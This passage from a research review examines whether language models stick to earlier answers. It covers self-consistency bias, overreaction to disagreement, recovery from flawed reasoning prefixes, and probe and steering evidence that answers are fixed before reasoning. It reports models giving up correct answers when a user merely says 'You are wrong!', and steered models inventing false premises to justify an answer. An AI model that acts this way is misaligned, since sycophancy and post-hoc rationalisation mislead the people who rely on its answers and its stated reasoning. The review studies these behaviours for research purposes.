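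Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original prompt included no such statement about Gemma's own answer. That statement is a reason to discount an answer from any source, so it could account for some of the change. A cleaner control would describe the accuracy of both sources as unknown or give the same accuracy for both.

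### Whose answer it is

Other experiments varied who appeared to have given the answer, without mentioning accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer placed either in the model's turn or in the user's message. They then asked the model how likely that answer was to be right. They tested all four options this way, not only the one the model preferred.

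Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's own turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". Three of every four options were wrong, so these averages mostly reflect extra confidence in wrong answers. Models that simply deferred to users would have shown the opposite pattern. The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B.

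This supports the self-consistency account and makes it less likely that the "accuracy unknown" sentence fully explains the third control. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in an answer, not whether the model later kept it.

Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it more likely to abandon its current answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had seven models write arguments for wrong options. In a new session, each model first answered the question. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option, either anonymously or with a note that the model had written it in an earlier session. The models abandoned their correct answers in 48.7 percent of cases when the argument was anonymous, and the note added 7.1 percentage points. The note raised the rate in every model, by 18.7 points in Qwen3.5-4B,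 7.0 in GPT-5.1 and 0.9 in Gemma 4 26B.

The note moved the model away from its answer in the current conversation, so a tendency to stick to whatever it had just said cannot explain this result. A tendency to give extra weight to any text labelled as its own would explain both this result and the third control. A more ordinary explanation is that the model learned it had argued for a different answer on another occasion, which is a fair reason to be less sure of its present one. The note did not mention that the researchers had ordered the model to argue for that option. The experiment also did not test attributing the argument to another named source, so any attribution at all might have had some effect.

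Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, looked at how models describe an option after someone has chosen it. One model picked between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. A second model learned of the decision and interpreted the neutral traits, and GPT-4o scored its interpretations from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most of the 19 models interpreted the same kinds of traits more favourably in the chosen candidate. In a similar task, 284 people did the same, with average scores of 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the other.

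With the wording "was chosen" in the prompt, the chosen candidate scored 2.30 and the rejected one −1.6. Changing the wording to "was chosen by you" moved the scores to 3.50 and −2.3. The gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points, so about two-thirds of the larger gap was present without telling the model that the choice was its own. This differs from Gemma's latitude answers, where the effect vanished under another model's name. The task may account for the difference, since a model interpreting the traits of a candidate who "was chosen" has reason to explain the choice, whoever made it. The increase is uncertain, because Zhuang and colleagues report a standard error of 2.09 on the score of 2.30.

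### Too much weight on disagreement

The visible answer made Gemma reluctant to switch, but opposing advice affected it far more than it should have. Suppose Gemma is 80 percent confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks a. If b is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30 percent of the time. If a is right, the adviser would pick it 70 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that b is right is now:

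(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Confidence should fall by 0.17, and b is still the better choice.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule. At that ratio, Gemma's confidence in this example would fall by 0.43, to 0.37, and it would switch its answer to a. The ratio was 2.44 in GPT-4o and 3.40 in Gemma 3 27B.

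Gemma still overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.0 when its first answer was visible, once the researchers had subtracted the confidence boost from seeing that answer. In the example, the advice would lower confidence by 0.34 and the visible answer would raise it by 0.21, leaving it at 0.67. That is close to the correct 0.63 only because the two errors nearly cancel. The errors also offset each other across the experiment, where Gemma's confidence after opposing advice was on average 0.09 too high with its answer visible and 0.30 too low with it hidden. Hiding the answer removes lock-in, but after opposing advice it made Gemma's confidence less accurate.

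Gemma's threshold for changing its answer shows the same oversensitivity. On a two-option question, switching makes sense only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than one's own confidence. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not up to a confidence of 0.96 when the adviser was 70 percent accurate, 0.92 when the adviser was 60 percent accurate, and 0.77 when the adviser was 50 percent accurate, which is no better than chance.

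Agreeing advice moved Gemma's confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues take this asymmetry between agreement and disagreement as evidence against simple sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever a user or adviser says, since a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well. Some of the asymmetry comes from the scale, because confidence that starts at 0.80 has much more room to fall than to rise. A model that counted the adviser's answer twice would drop from 0.80 to 0.42 after disagreement, 2.2 times the correct change, but would rise only to 0.96 after agreement, 1.5 times the correct change. Gemma's 1.1 is below 1.5, so the scale probably doesn't explain all of the asymmetry.

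On a question with two options, an adviser who disagrees also reveals the alternative. Tran separated the two by using open-ended questions with short answers. When the user only said "I think that's wrong", the models abandoned some correct answers but corrected almost no wrong ones. When the user named the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B corrected between 75 and 95 percent of the 81 persistent errors, depending on the phrasing. Naming a plausible wrong answer led models away from correct ones. Much of the apparent sensitivity to criticism in the latitude experiment may therefore be a readiness to adopt whatever answer the adviser supplies.

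Disagreement without any argument still has a large effect on some newer models. *Certainty robustness* (2026) followed each answer with "You are wrong!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49, GPT-5.2 from 133 to 114, and Gemini 3 Pro from 169 to 166. Each model corrected 11 wrong answers, so they differed almost entirely in how many right answers they gave up. All three could see their first answers throughout, but any protection this gave was too weak to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 from giving up most of its correct answers.

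### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities, but most users see only the confidence a model states, which behaves differently. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and, in a separate step, state their confidence. He then showed each model its answer again and had it choose between passing the answer on to a user and responding "I don't know".

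Kumaran compared how well each kind of confidence predicted whether an answer was right and whether the model would pass it on. The score for correctness is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The score for the decision compares answers passed on with answers withheld in the same way. Random guessing would score 0.5 on either. Stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average for the decision than for correctness. Confidence from token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

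The difference could arise without any special link to commitment. If a model withholds every answer below a certain level of stated confidence, that confidence will predict the decision well even if it is only a rough estimate of correctness. For the four models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but did not predict correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore partly reflects how likely a model is to stand by its answer, apart from whether the answer is correct.

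This makes the rise of 0.21 in the earlier experiment more informative. The rise appeared in token probabilities, the measure that otherwise follows correctness more closely, so it isn't just a confident way of talking. But the 2026 experiment doesn't establish that giving an answer makes a model willing to stand by it, because in every condition the model saw its first answer when it made its decision.

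### Assertive and hedged answers

None of these experiments changed how confidently the model had worded its first answer. In the latitude study, the visible answer was always "My answer is b". No published experiment seems to have kept a model's earlier answer the same, varied only whether the wording was assertive or hedged, and measured whether the model kept that answer. The existing results therefore show that a visible answer has an effect, but not that a confident one has a larger effect.

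Some studies come close to testing whether the wording of a model's first answer affects its later ones. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models were more likely to abandon a correct answer later if they had hedged more when first giving it. But models presumably hedge more when they are less sure, which would make them easier to sway however they had worded the answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) prompted models for their confidence before challenging their answers, and many gave up correct answers even when their stated confidence was high. But the researchers removed the confidence statement from the conversation before the challenge, so its wording couldn't influence the models' later responses.

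*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) cites earlier findings that words such as "might" and "definitely" can sway models' judgments of whether a text is accurate, and reports that models tend to make text sound more certain when they rewrite it. Both findings make it plausible that wording has an effect, but neither concerns an answer the model has to keep or abandon. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) compared hedged and assertive versions of the same content, but measured their effect on human readers.

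The two-turn design would need only a small change. After the model answers, the experimenter could show it one of four statements, chosen at random: "My answer is definitely b", "My answer is b", "My answer might be b" or "My answer is xx". Random choice would break the link between hedging and how sure the model was. If the model then switched less often after "definitely" than after "might" on the same questions, the wording would be the cause.

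Even then, the model might be treating the wording as evidence, which would be reasonable if its hedged answers are usually weaker. A second version of the experiment could state in the prompt that the wording was random. Any remaining difference would then be a bias. The comparison would also matter in practice, because a hedge keeps some of the model's doubt in the context, but it is still unknown whether a model uses its own hedges when it decides again.

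## Making a model continue from a wrong beginning

The latitude questions had one-letter answers, so there was no later reasoning for a wrong answer to affect. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a mistake near the start can affect everything after it. To measure that effect, researchers take a response that ended in a wrong answer, keep only its opening, and have the same model continue from it many times.

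### The first 15 percent of a failed response

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) ran this test on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The models were QwQ-32B and smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. Each model attempted every problem 32 times. The researchers chose ten problems that the model had solved only some of the time and kept the first 15 percent of one failed response to each. The model wrote 16 continuations of each prefix. Its accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when it started the same problems from scratch. The researchers call this the prefix dominance trap.

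The text the model happened to write in its first 15 percent must cause the fall in accuracy, because only that text differs between the arms. Both arms use the same problems, so difficulty can't explain the fall, and any preference the model had before it started writing would lower accuracy equally in both.

The size of the fall is much less certain, because the 160 continuations came from only ten prefixes. If the fall varied from prefix to prefix with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average would have a standard error of about 9.5 points, and a fall of 20 points would be only about two standard errors. Every model tested showed a similar fall, which makes the estimate more credible.

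In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger experiment. They took four correct and four incorrect responses per problem from the same family of DeepSeek-trained models, kept the first 15 percent of each, and sampled eight continuations. The problems came from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Openings from incorrect responses lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and openings from correct ones raised it by up to 20.2, though the typical effect was smaller.

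Openings from successful responses also helped in the first experiment, but they didn't guarantee success. The 14-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 74 percent of its continuations from them.

### Why some fall is certain

An experiment that takes its openings from failed responses will find a fall whenever openings matter at all. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Half of its openings are promising and lead to the right answer in 80 percent of cases, and the other half are poor and do so in 20 percent. Four out of five failed responses then have a poor opening, and continuations from failed responses succeed at a rate of

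0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32

This is a fall of 18 points, close to the one in the experiment. By the same arithmetic, continuations from successful responses succeed 68 percent of the time. More generally, let q be the success rate from a particular opening and p the average of q over all the openings a model writes for a problem. Then:

average success from failed openings = p − Var(q) / (1 − p)

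average success from successful openings = p + Var(q) / p

The fall therefore measures how much a model's openings differ in quality. They might differ because one contains a false statement or begins a method that takes too long. A model with no tendency to defend its earlier words would also show a fall.

One published example shows that a model can fail without keeping the mistake in the opening it was given. The problem is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² (a squared diagonal) for every rhombus drawn on a certain hyperbola. The opening, taken from a failed response, sets up the equations correctly but then states that the problem calls for the supremum, the least upper bound, when it calls for a lower bound. In the continuation, the model dropped this false claim and looked for a lower bound, but it got 80 instead of 480.

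### Wrong again, but with which answer?

Lock-in means commitment to a particular answer, but the prefix experiments measure only whether the final answer is right, and the first 15 percent of a long chain of thought may not state any answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) kept the first 75 percent of responses to AIME 2025 problems and had the model regenerate the rest. The model usually failed to repair flawed reasoning but sometimes reached a different wrong answer, so a flawed beginning can lower accuracy without locking the model in to a particular answer.

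When the context contains a specific wrong answer, models often repeat it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers in earlier turns of a conversation, and more than 75 percent of the models' wrong choices then repeated a mistake from the context. With four options and one planted mistake, random errors would match it a third of the time. The models' answers also varied less over 50 attempts, even when the answers in the context were wrong.

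Some wrong answers seem to persist whatever opening the model is given. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) identified 33 competition problems, out of 1,060, on which further training had locked models into repeating the same wrong answer. For nine of these problems, the model had produced a correct solution before that training. Giving the trained model, ProRL, up to the first 4,096 tokens of that solution did not lead it to the right answer. In one response to a locked problem, the model worked out the step it needed, wrote "Wait, perhaps another way", and abandoned that step. An internal preference for the wrong answer explains the failures after a correct opening better than an early assertion does. But the test covered only nine problems, selected because the model's errors on them were so persistent.

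### Recovery along a failed response

Researchers can cut a failed response at several points and measure how the recovery rate changes along it. The rate has to reach zero by the end, because the complete response is wrong, so a decline proves nothing by itself, but where it happens is useful information.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, cut failed responses at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of their length and had the model continue from each cut. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, on AMC 2023 problems, and DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on AIME 2025. They counted how many prefixes lowered accuracy by more than 25 percent, and how many by more than 75 percent, relative to starting from scratch. Longer prefixes lowered accuracy more, but in most failed responses the first 20 percent already lowered it substantially. *Training Reasoning Models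 on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) measured accuracy at every tenth of a wrong response, on 131 problems with 32 continuations per cut, and included a base model with no special training in recovery. It also found that accuracy fell as the prefix included more of the wrong response.

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) report a different pattern in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*. They took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten equally spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations per cut. In the attempts they display, the recovery rate is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low, so these attempts could still have succeeded early on.

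The late drop may also have occurred because the model ran out of tokens. The prefix and its continuation together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, so a cut near the end of a long response left the model only a few hundred to find the error and solve the problem. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's responses averaged about 7,700 tokens under the same limit, so many of them probably stopped before reaching an answer, and some of the attempts counted as failed may have contained no error.

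Observational evidence also suggests that early errors harm later reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that final accuracy was 40 percent lower when the answer implied by a model's first reasoning step was wrong. The drop was 33 percent on the easiest problems and 43 percent on the hardest. Grouping problems by difficulty only partly controls for differences between them, because problems within a group still vary.

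### Thinking traps

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, tried to find exactly where a response goes wrong. They collected 484 wrong responses to hard competition problems from four models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Another model, GLM-4.7, read each response alongside the correct answer and marked the earliest wrong commitment, such as an unjustified assumption that narrowed all the later reasoning. The researchers call this commitment a thinking trap if the model's later checks and fresh attempts fail to undo it. They found traps in 89 percent of the wrong responses, from 93 percent for the smallest model to 80 percent for the largest. Of these traps, 44 percent came in the first fifth of the response.

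The 89 percent figure is less striking than it sounds, because almost any wrong derivation contains a first serious error that the model never corrected. Otherwise the answer would be right. GLM-4.7 also had the correct answer, which made it easy to find an error to blame. Two people checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 93 percent. However, when preparing a related set of 4,680 labelled responses, the researchers discarded 406 in which GLM-4.7 had reported a trap with no escape even though the final answer was correct.

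Their resampling experiment is better evidence. They cut responses just before the predicted trap, or later, at a point where the model was already questioning its work, or at random, and measured how often new continuations were right:

| Model size (parameters) | Cut before the trap | Cut at a later moment of doubt | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
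| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Leaving the wrong commitment in the context lowered scores by 4 to 11 points, but even with it removed, the models failed more than four times out of five. On most of these problems they must have made the same mistake again or a different one. The experiment doesn't include a comparison with starting from scratch, so it can't show whether keeping the text before the trap helped.

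Early mistakes were also easier to escape than late ones, which contradicts the idea that the earliest mistakes bind the model most. On a subset of the responses, the escape rate was 16 to 20 percent for traps in the first fifth of the response and 10 to 11 percent for traps in the last fifth. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model having more of the response left in which to reconsider after an early error.

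*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise went back to the last valid step before an error and sampled new continuations. Some failures persisted, but in others at least one continuation reached the right answer. One success among several samples is a generous standard for recoverability, but it shows that the model could have avoided the error, which was partly due to chance in sampling.

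### Two repairs while the model is running

The 2025 study of bad openings also tested a way to recover from them by sharing summaries between parallel attempts at the same problem. Every few thousand tokens, the model pauses each attempt, writes a summary of at most 256 tokens, reads a few summaries from other attempts, and continues. For the 14-billion-parameter model, starting from a bad opening scored 19.88 points lower than starting from nothing, and sharing summaries cut that gap to 7.81 points.

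Sharing summaries is better described as a general improvement than as a cure for bad openings, because it helped about as much after good ones. It raised the same model's accuracy after good openings from 74.4 to 87.5 percent, a gain of 13 points, and reduced the gap after bad openings by 12 points. Even when every attempt began badly, sharing raised accuracy from 28.75 to 41.88 percent in a version with openings twice as long. The useful summaries in that case presumably came from attempts that had recovered by themselves.

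Timing mattered too. In QwQ-32B, summaries from other attempts changed the course of an attempt in 18 percent of exchanges at 8,000 tokens but only 6 percent at 24,000. This could be because the model becomes more committed to its answer as it writes, or because it has done more to check the answer by then.

An operator can also delete the error instead of adding information. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to predict where a trap begins and how likely the reasoning model is to escape it unaided. If escape looks unlikely, the software deletes everything from the start of the trap and has the model continue from there, sometimes with more random sampling or an added instruction to rethink the problem. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 48.9 to 50.6 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model, from 64.5 to 69.1 percent in the 8-billion model, and from 67.0 to 68.5 percent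 in the 20-billion model, but fell from 80.6 to 79.2 percent in the 120-billion model. The restarts also used 31 percent more tokens than the four ordinary attempts they were compared with.

Locating the error precisely may not be essential. Chen and colleagues also tried cutting responses at fixed points on four benchmarks. There, the 20-billion-parameter model scored 71.5 percent without restarts, 73.1 with a fixed cut three-quarters of the way through the response, and 73.9 with the predicted cut. The fixed cut achieved about two-thirds of the predicted cut's gain. But in the 4-billion-parameter model, fixed cuts gave no real improvement and the predicted cut added about 2 points.

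Having the model write a word such as "Wait" after a bad opening has had limited effect. Sun and colleagues tried "wait" and "however" and recovered at most 9.2 points. Jeon and colleagues inserted "Wait", "Hmm", a full instruction to try another way, and even "Turtle" into the model's own response, and the recovery rate barely changed. It rose substantially when they put the same text in a new user message, and even an empty user message improved accuracy. Their complete method, which learns where to cut and then adds the user message "Resolve this concisely.", raised average accuracy over four models from 37.1 to 55.3 percent.

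Much of the gain from the new message probably comes from the model finishing in time. The message closes the model's current reasoning block and tells it to be brief, so the model is more likely to answer within 8,192 tokens. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, the advantage over ordinary attempts disappeared in two of the three models they tested and shrank to 7 points in the third. The gain therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is bound by its own unfinished turn and that a new turn frees it.

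### Corrupted reasoning and the answer line

Researchers can also plant an error in a complete chain of thought, then ask a model to read it and answer. In early tests, Lanham and colleagues (2023) shortened or corrupted the reasoning and found that accuracy could fall, which suggested that at least some of the written reasoning affects the answer. Later studies used the method to identify which steps matter most. Garcia (2026) shows in *The Last Word Often Wins* that what looks like an effect of reasoning in these tests can be the effect of a stated answer.

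Garcia used grade-school word problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and corrupted the first, middle or last third of the solution by changing numbers and swapping operations, for example plus for minus. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, answered 97 percent of problems correctly with the solution intact. Corrupting the first or middle third made no difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21 percent. Most of that drop came from altering the stated answer, not the final reasoning steps. When Garcia removed the answer line and corrupted the last third again, accuracy fell only from 96 to 92 percent.

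A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each of the four combinations. The table gives the share of correct answers from Qwen 2.5-3B:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

When the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong, the model gave that line's wrong answer 56 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B behaved almost identically, with 100 and 35 percent in the top row and 99 and 5 percent in the bottom row.

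Corrupting the reasoning changes accuracy by only 1 to 5 points when the answer line is correct. Garcia concludes that the corruption matters very little, but reasoning has a much larger effect when the answer line is wrong. Correct reasoning then raises accuracy from 2 to 40 percent in the smaller model and from 5 to 35 percent in the larger. The models often followed the wrong answer line, but in over a third of cases they followed the correct reasoning above it instead.

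In a control that gave Qwen 2.5-3B only the question and no reasoning, it got 6 percent right, so it wasn't ignoring the written reasoning and solving the problems without it. It also followed the wrong line about as often when it had written the reasoning itself (69 percent) as when someone else had (63 percent), a difference well within chance.

The control most relevant to early assertions moved the wrong answer from the last line to a header above the question. When the wrong answer was the last line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59 percent of problems. When it was in the header, with the same correct reasoning after it, the model followed it in 2 percent and got 94 percent right. A wrong answer at the start therefore had almost no direct effect when correct reasoning came after it. In an ordinary response, though, the model writes that reasoning itself with the wrong answer already in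 the context, which may change the reasoning. Garcia's experiment excludes this indirect effect because it fixes the reasoning in advance.

Some larger models are also less influenced by the last line. On the same kind of problem, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so only 1 percent of the time. Garcia tested no larger models, so the effect may be absent from today's leading models, at least on problems this easy.

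The finding also affects how to read the recovery curves. Reasoning models often write down an answer and then check it, so a prefix taken late in a failed response may well explicitly state a wrong answer. A low recovery rate from that prefix could come from the stated answer and not from the flawed reasoning around it. Garcia recommends that studies of this kind test the model on the question alone, record where the text states its answer, and corrupt every part of the reasoning, not only one.

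### What a prefill can show

A wrong opening usually contains both false premises and a commitment to an answer. Suppose a model has written "There are 12 ways to seat the guests" when there are 24. If it reasons correctly from there without rechecking the count, it will get the wrong total even if it hasn't committed to an answer. It is relying on an earlier step, which is often reasonable in a long calculation. "The answer must be 12, let me check" contains a commitment because it states the conclusion before the work. The prefix experiments don't separate the two, so their 20-point falls reflect the combined effect of false premises, poor choices of method and whatever commitment the openings contained.

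*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) places an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's reasoning, lets the model continue, and compares the result with uninterrupted reasoning. This gives the experimenter full control over the error, but the model didn't produce the thought itself, which may make the thought easier to reject or more disruptive. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models can sometimes detect that someone has inserted text into their responses.

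To isolate lock-in, an experimenter would need to give the model the same question with several different beginnings:

| Beginning of the response | What it measures or controls for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the model reaches each answer anyway |
| A wrong opening from one of the model's own failed runs, including an asserted answer | The full effect of a bad start |
| The same opening with the assertion replaced by a neutral sentence | False premises without the commitment |
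| The assertion alone | The commitment without the false premises |
| An equally long opening from a successful run | The effect of having any opening at all |
| Inserted text that favours the model's usual answer | The effect of insertion itself |
| The wrong opening, moved to the user's message | Copying, or trust in any text whoever wrote it |

The experimenter should give every arm equal room to reason and record which answer the model reaches, not just whether it is right. The number of different openings matters more than the number of continuations from each. The premises are the same in the second and third rows, so if the model ends at the asserted answer more often in the second, the assertion caused the difference.

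## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

The strongest rival explanation to lock-in is pre-commitment, in which the model has already fixed its final answer internally before it writes the text that seems to derive it. Text written to fit an answer the model already has is called post-hoc reasoning. To find out how common this is, researchers look for the answer inside the model or make the model answer before it has finished reasoning.

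### Reading the answer before the first word

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these activations, such as the answer the model is about to give. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at that colon.

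They averaged the activations over the questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. The more closely the activations for a new question point along w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Cox and colleagues scored how well the probes separated "yes" from "no" questions using the same measure Kumaran used for confidence, where guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.99 on anachronisms and social questions, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic.

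These probes predicted both the model's mistakes and its correct answers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67 percent of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected real anachronisms would have scored only about 0.7 at predicting its answers, but the actual score was 0.99. The lower scores on logic make sense because those questions take some working out. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on them from 65 to 90 percent, so the model can't have settled all of its answers in advance.

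### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A probe can pick up a by-product of the answer that has no influence on it. Cox and colleagues therefore also tried steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to see whether its output changes. They took questions the model had answered correctly and, at every token after the prompt, replaced the activations x with

x + αw

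A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, the researchers also pushed with random vectors of the same length, at right angles to w. Any large enough push can wreck a model's reasoning, and a model that is guessing changes half its answers to yes-or-no questions. With random vectors, the share of changed answers levelled off at around half. Pushing along w changed more answers for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the larger models, because random pushes changed fewer of their answers.

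In one sports question, the model at first correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and judged the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because the model makes up a premise that supports the answer. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow. In one question, limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, and the task was to judge whether that was plausible. When steered towards "no", Gemma 2 2B repeated that limes were the cheapest and then answered "No".

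The model invented evidence in the Messi response, as GPT-4 did when it claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, but here it did so before it had written an answer.

Many of the steered responses were incoherent. GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 responses in which steering had produced a wrong answer. It found 47 with a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 with both faults. It labeled the other five sound. When it classified the same responses again, 81.5 percent of the labels were the same.

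The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer. In cases like the limes, the push may have changed that answer from "Yes" to "No" without affecting any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer. Responses like the one about Messi are better evidence of an internal cause because the push also changed the reasoning.

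The results were much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tested. Its probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering along w changed barely more answers than random pushes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an outside tool. They could often read the decision before the model began to reason, and steering reversed it in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and test. After a reversal, the models' reasoning often justified the new decision.

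### Deleting the reasoning and replacing it

Cox and colleagues also changed the written reasoning without directly changing the activations. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses, replaced the reasoning with "...", and had the model answer. In a second version, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range over the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average.

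| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed after deletion | Answers changed after wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social | none | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Deleting the reasoning changed no more than a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which supports pre-commitment. But wrong reasoning changed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model, even though the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly. The models therefore often followed wrong reasoning on questions they could answer without any. They weren't copying a stated answer, as in Garcia's experiments, because the edited reasoning didn't contain one.

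A model can therefore have an answer before it writes its reasoning and still change that answer because of the reasoning. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly". Pre-commitment thus doesn't rule out lock-in, since text in the model's own response may still change its final answer. However, the inserted text was a complete argument, which is likely to be more persuasive than a bare "No".

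The deletion test probably understates how much the models need to reason. Qwen 2.5 3B changed none of its 50 logic answers after deletion, even though its accuracy on that task is 11 points lower when it answers without reasoning. The deletion prompts still contained four worked examples with their reasoning, which Cox and colleagues think made the questions easier.

### Walking to the car wash

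*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a Mastodon user who told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B a version of the question 210 times, using five different system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) with the model's reasoning mode on and off. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving, the correct answer, 10 times. It gave no recommendation the other 6 times. Nine of the ten correct answers came with reasoning on, but even then the model was wrong in 85 to 100 percent of sampled responses, depending on the prompt. Reasoning had seemed to help much more in an earlier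 run, where a 1,024-token limit cut off many responses before they reached a recommendation. The apparent benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

A model can make this mistake without writing "walk" early. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to the short distance, which is so prominent in the question that models look for the best way to cover it and overlook the purpose of the trip. Such a misreading would affect both the reasoning and the answer.

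Jo also looked for the answer in Qwen's activations, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before Qwen stated its recommendation, the oracle predicted "walk" in 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking, compared with 17 percent of the time on unrelated prompts. But it also predicted "walk" in five of the six responses that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is Qwen's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

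If the oracle still outputs "walk" immediately before the model recommends driving, though, it can't be detecting a settled decision. It may be detecting the subject of a short trip, which the unrelated prompts didn't share. The oracle's accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When its input included activations from the written recommendation, it identified that recommendation in 11 of 16 cases if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 if asked an open question. The study covers one question and one small model, with 22 responses in the oracle test, so it is stronger evidence of a persistent error than of an internal commitment.

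A test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 provides some evidence in the other direction. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the model was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. With a ten-line prompt that told it to go through the situation, task, action and result, it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same instruction into two versions of a much longer prompt from an interview-coaching product, which also told the model to "Lead with specifics". The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with the other. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

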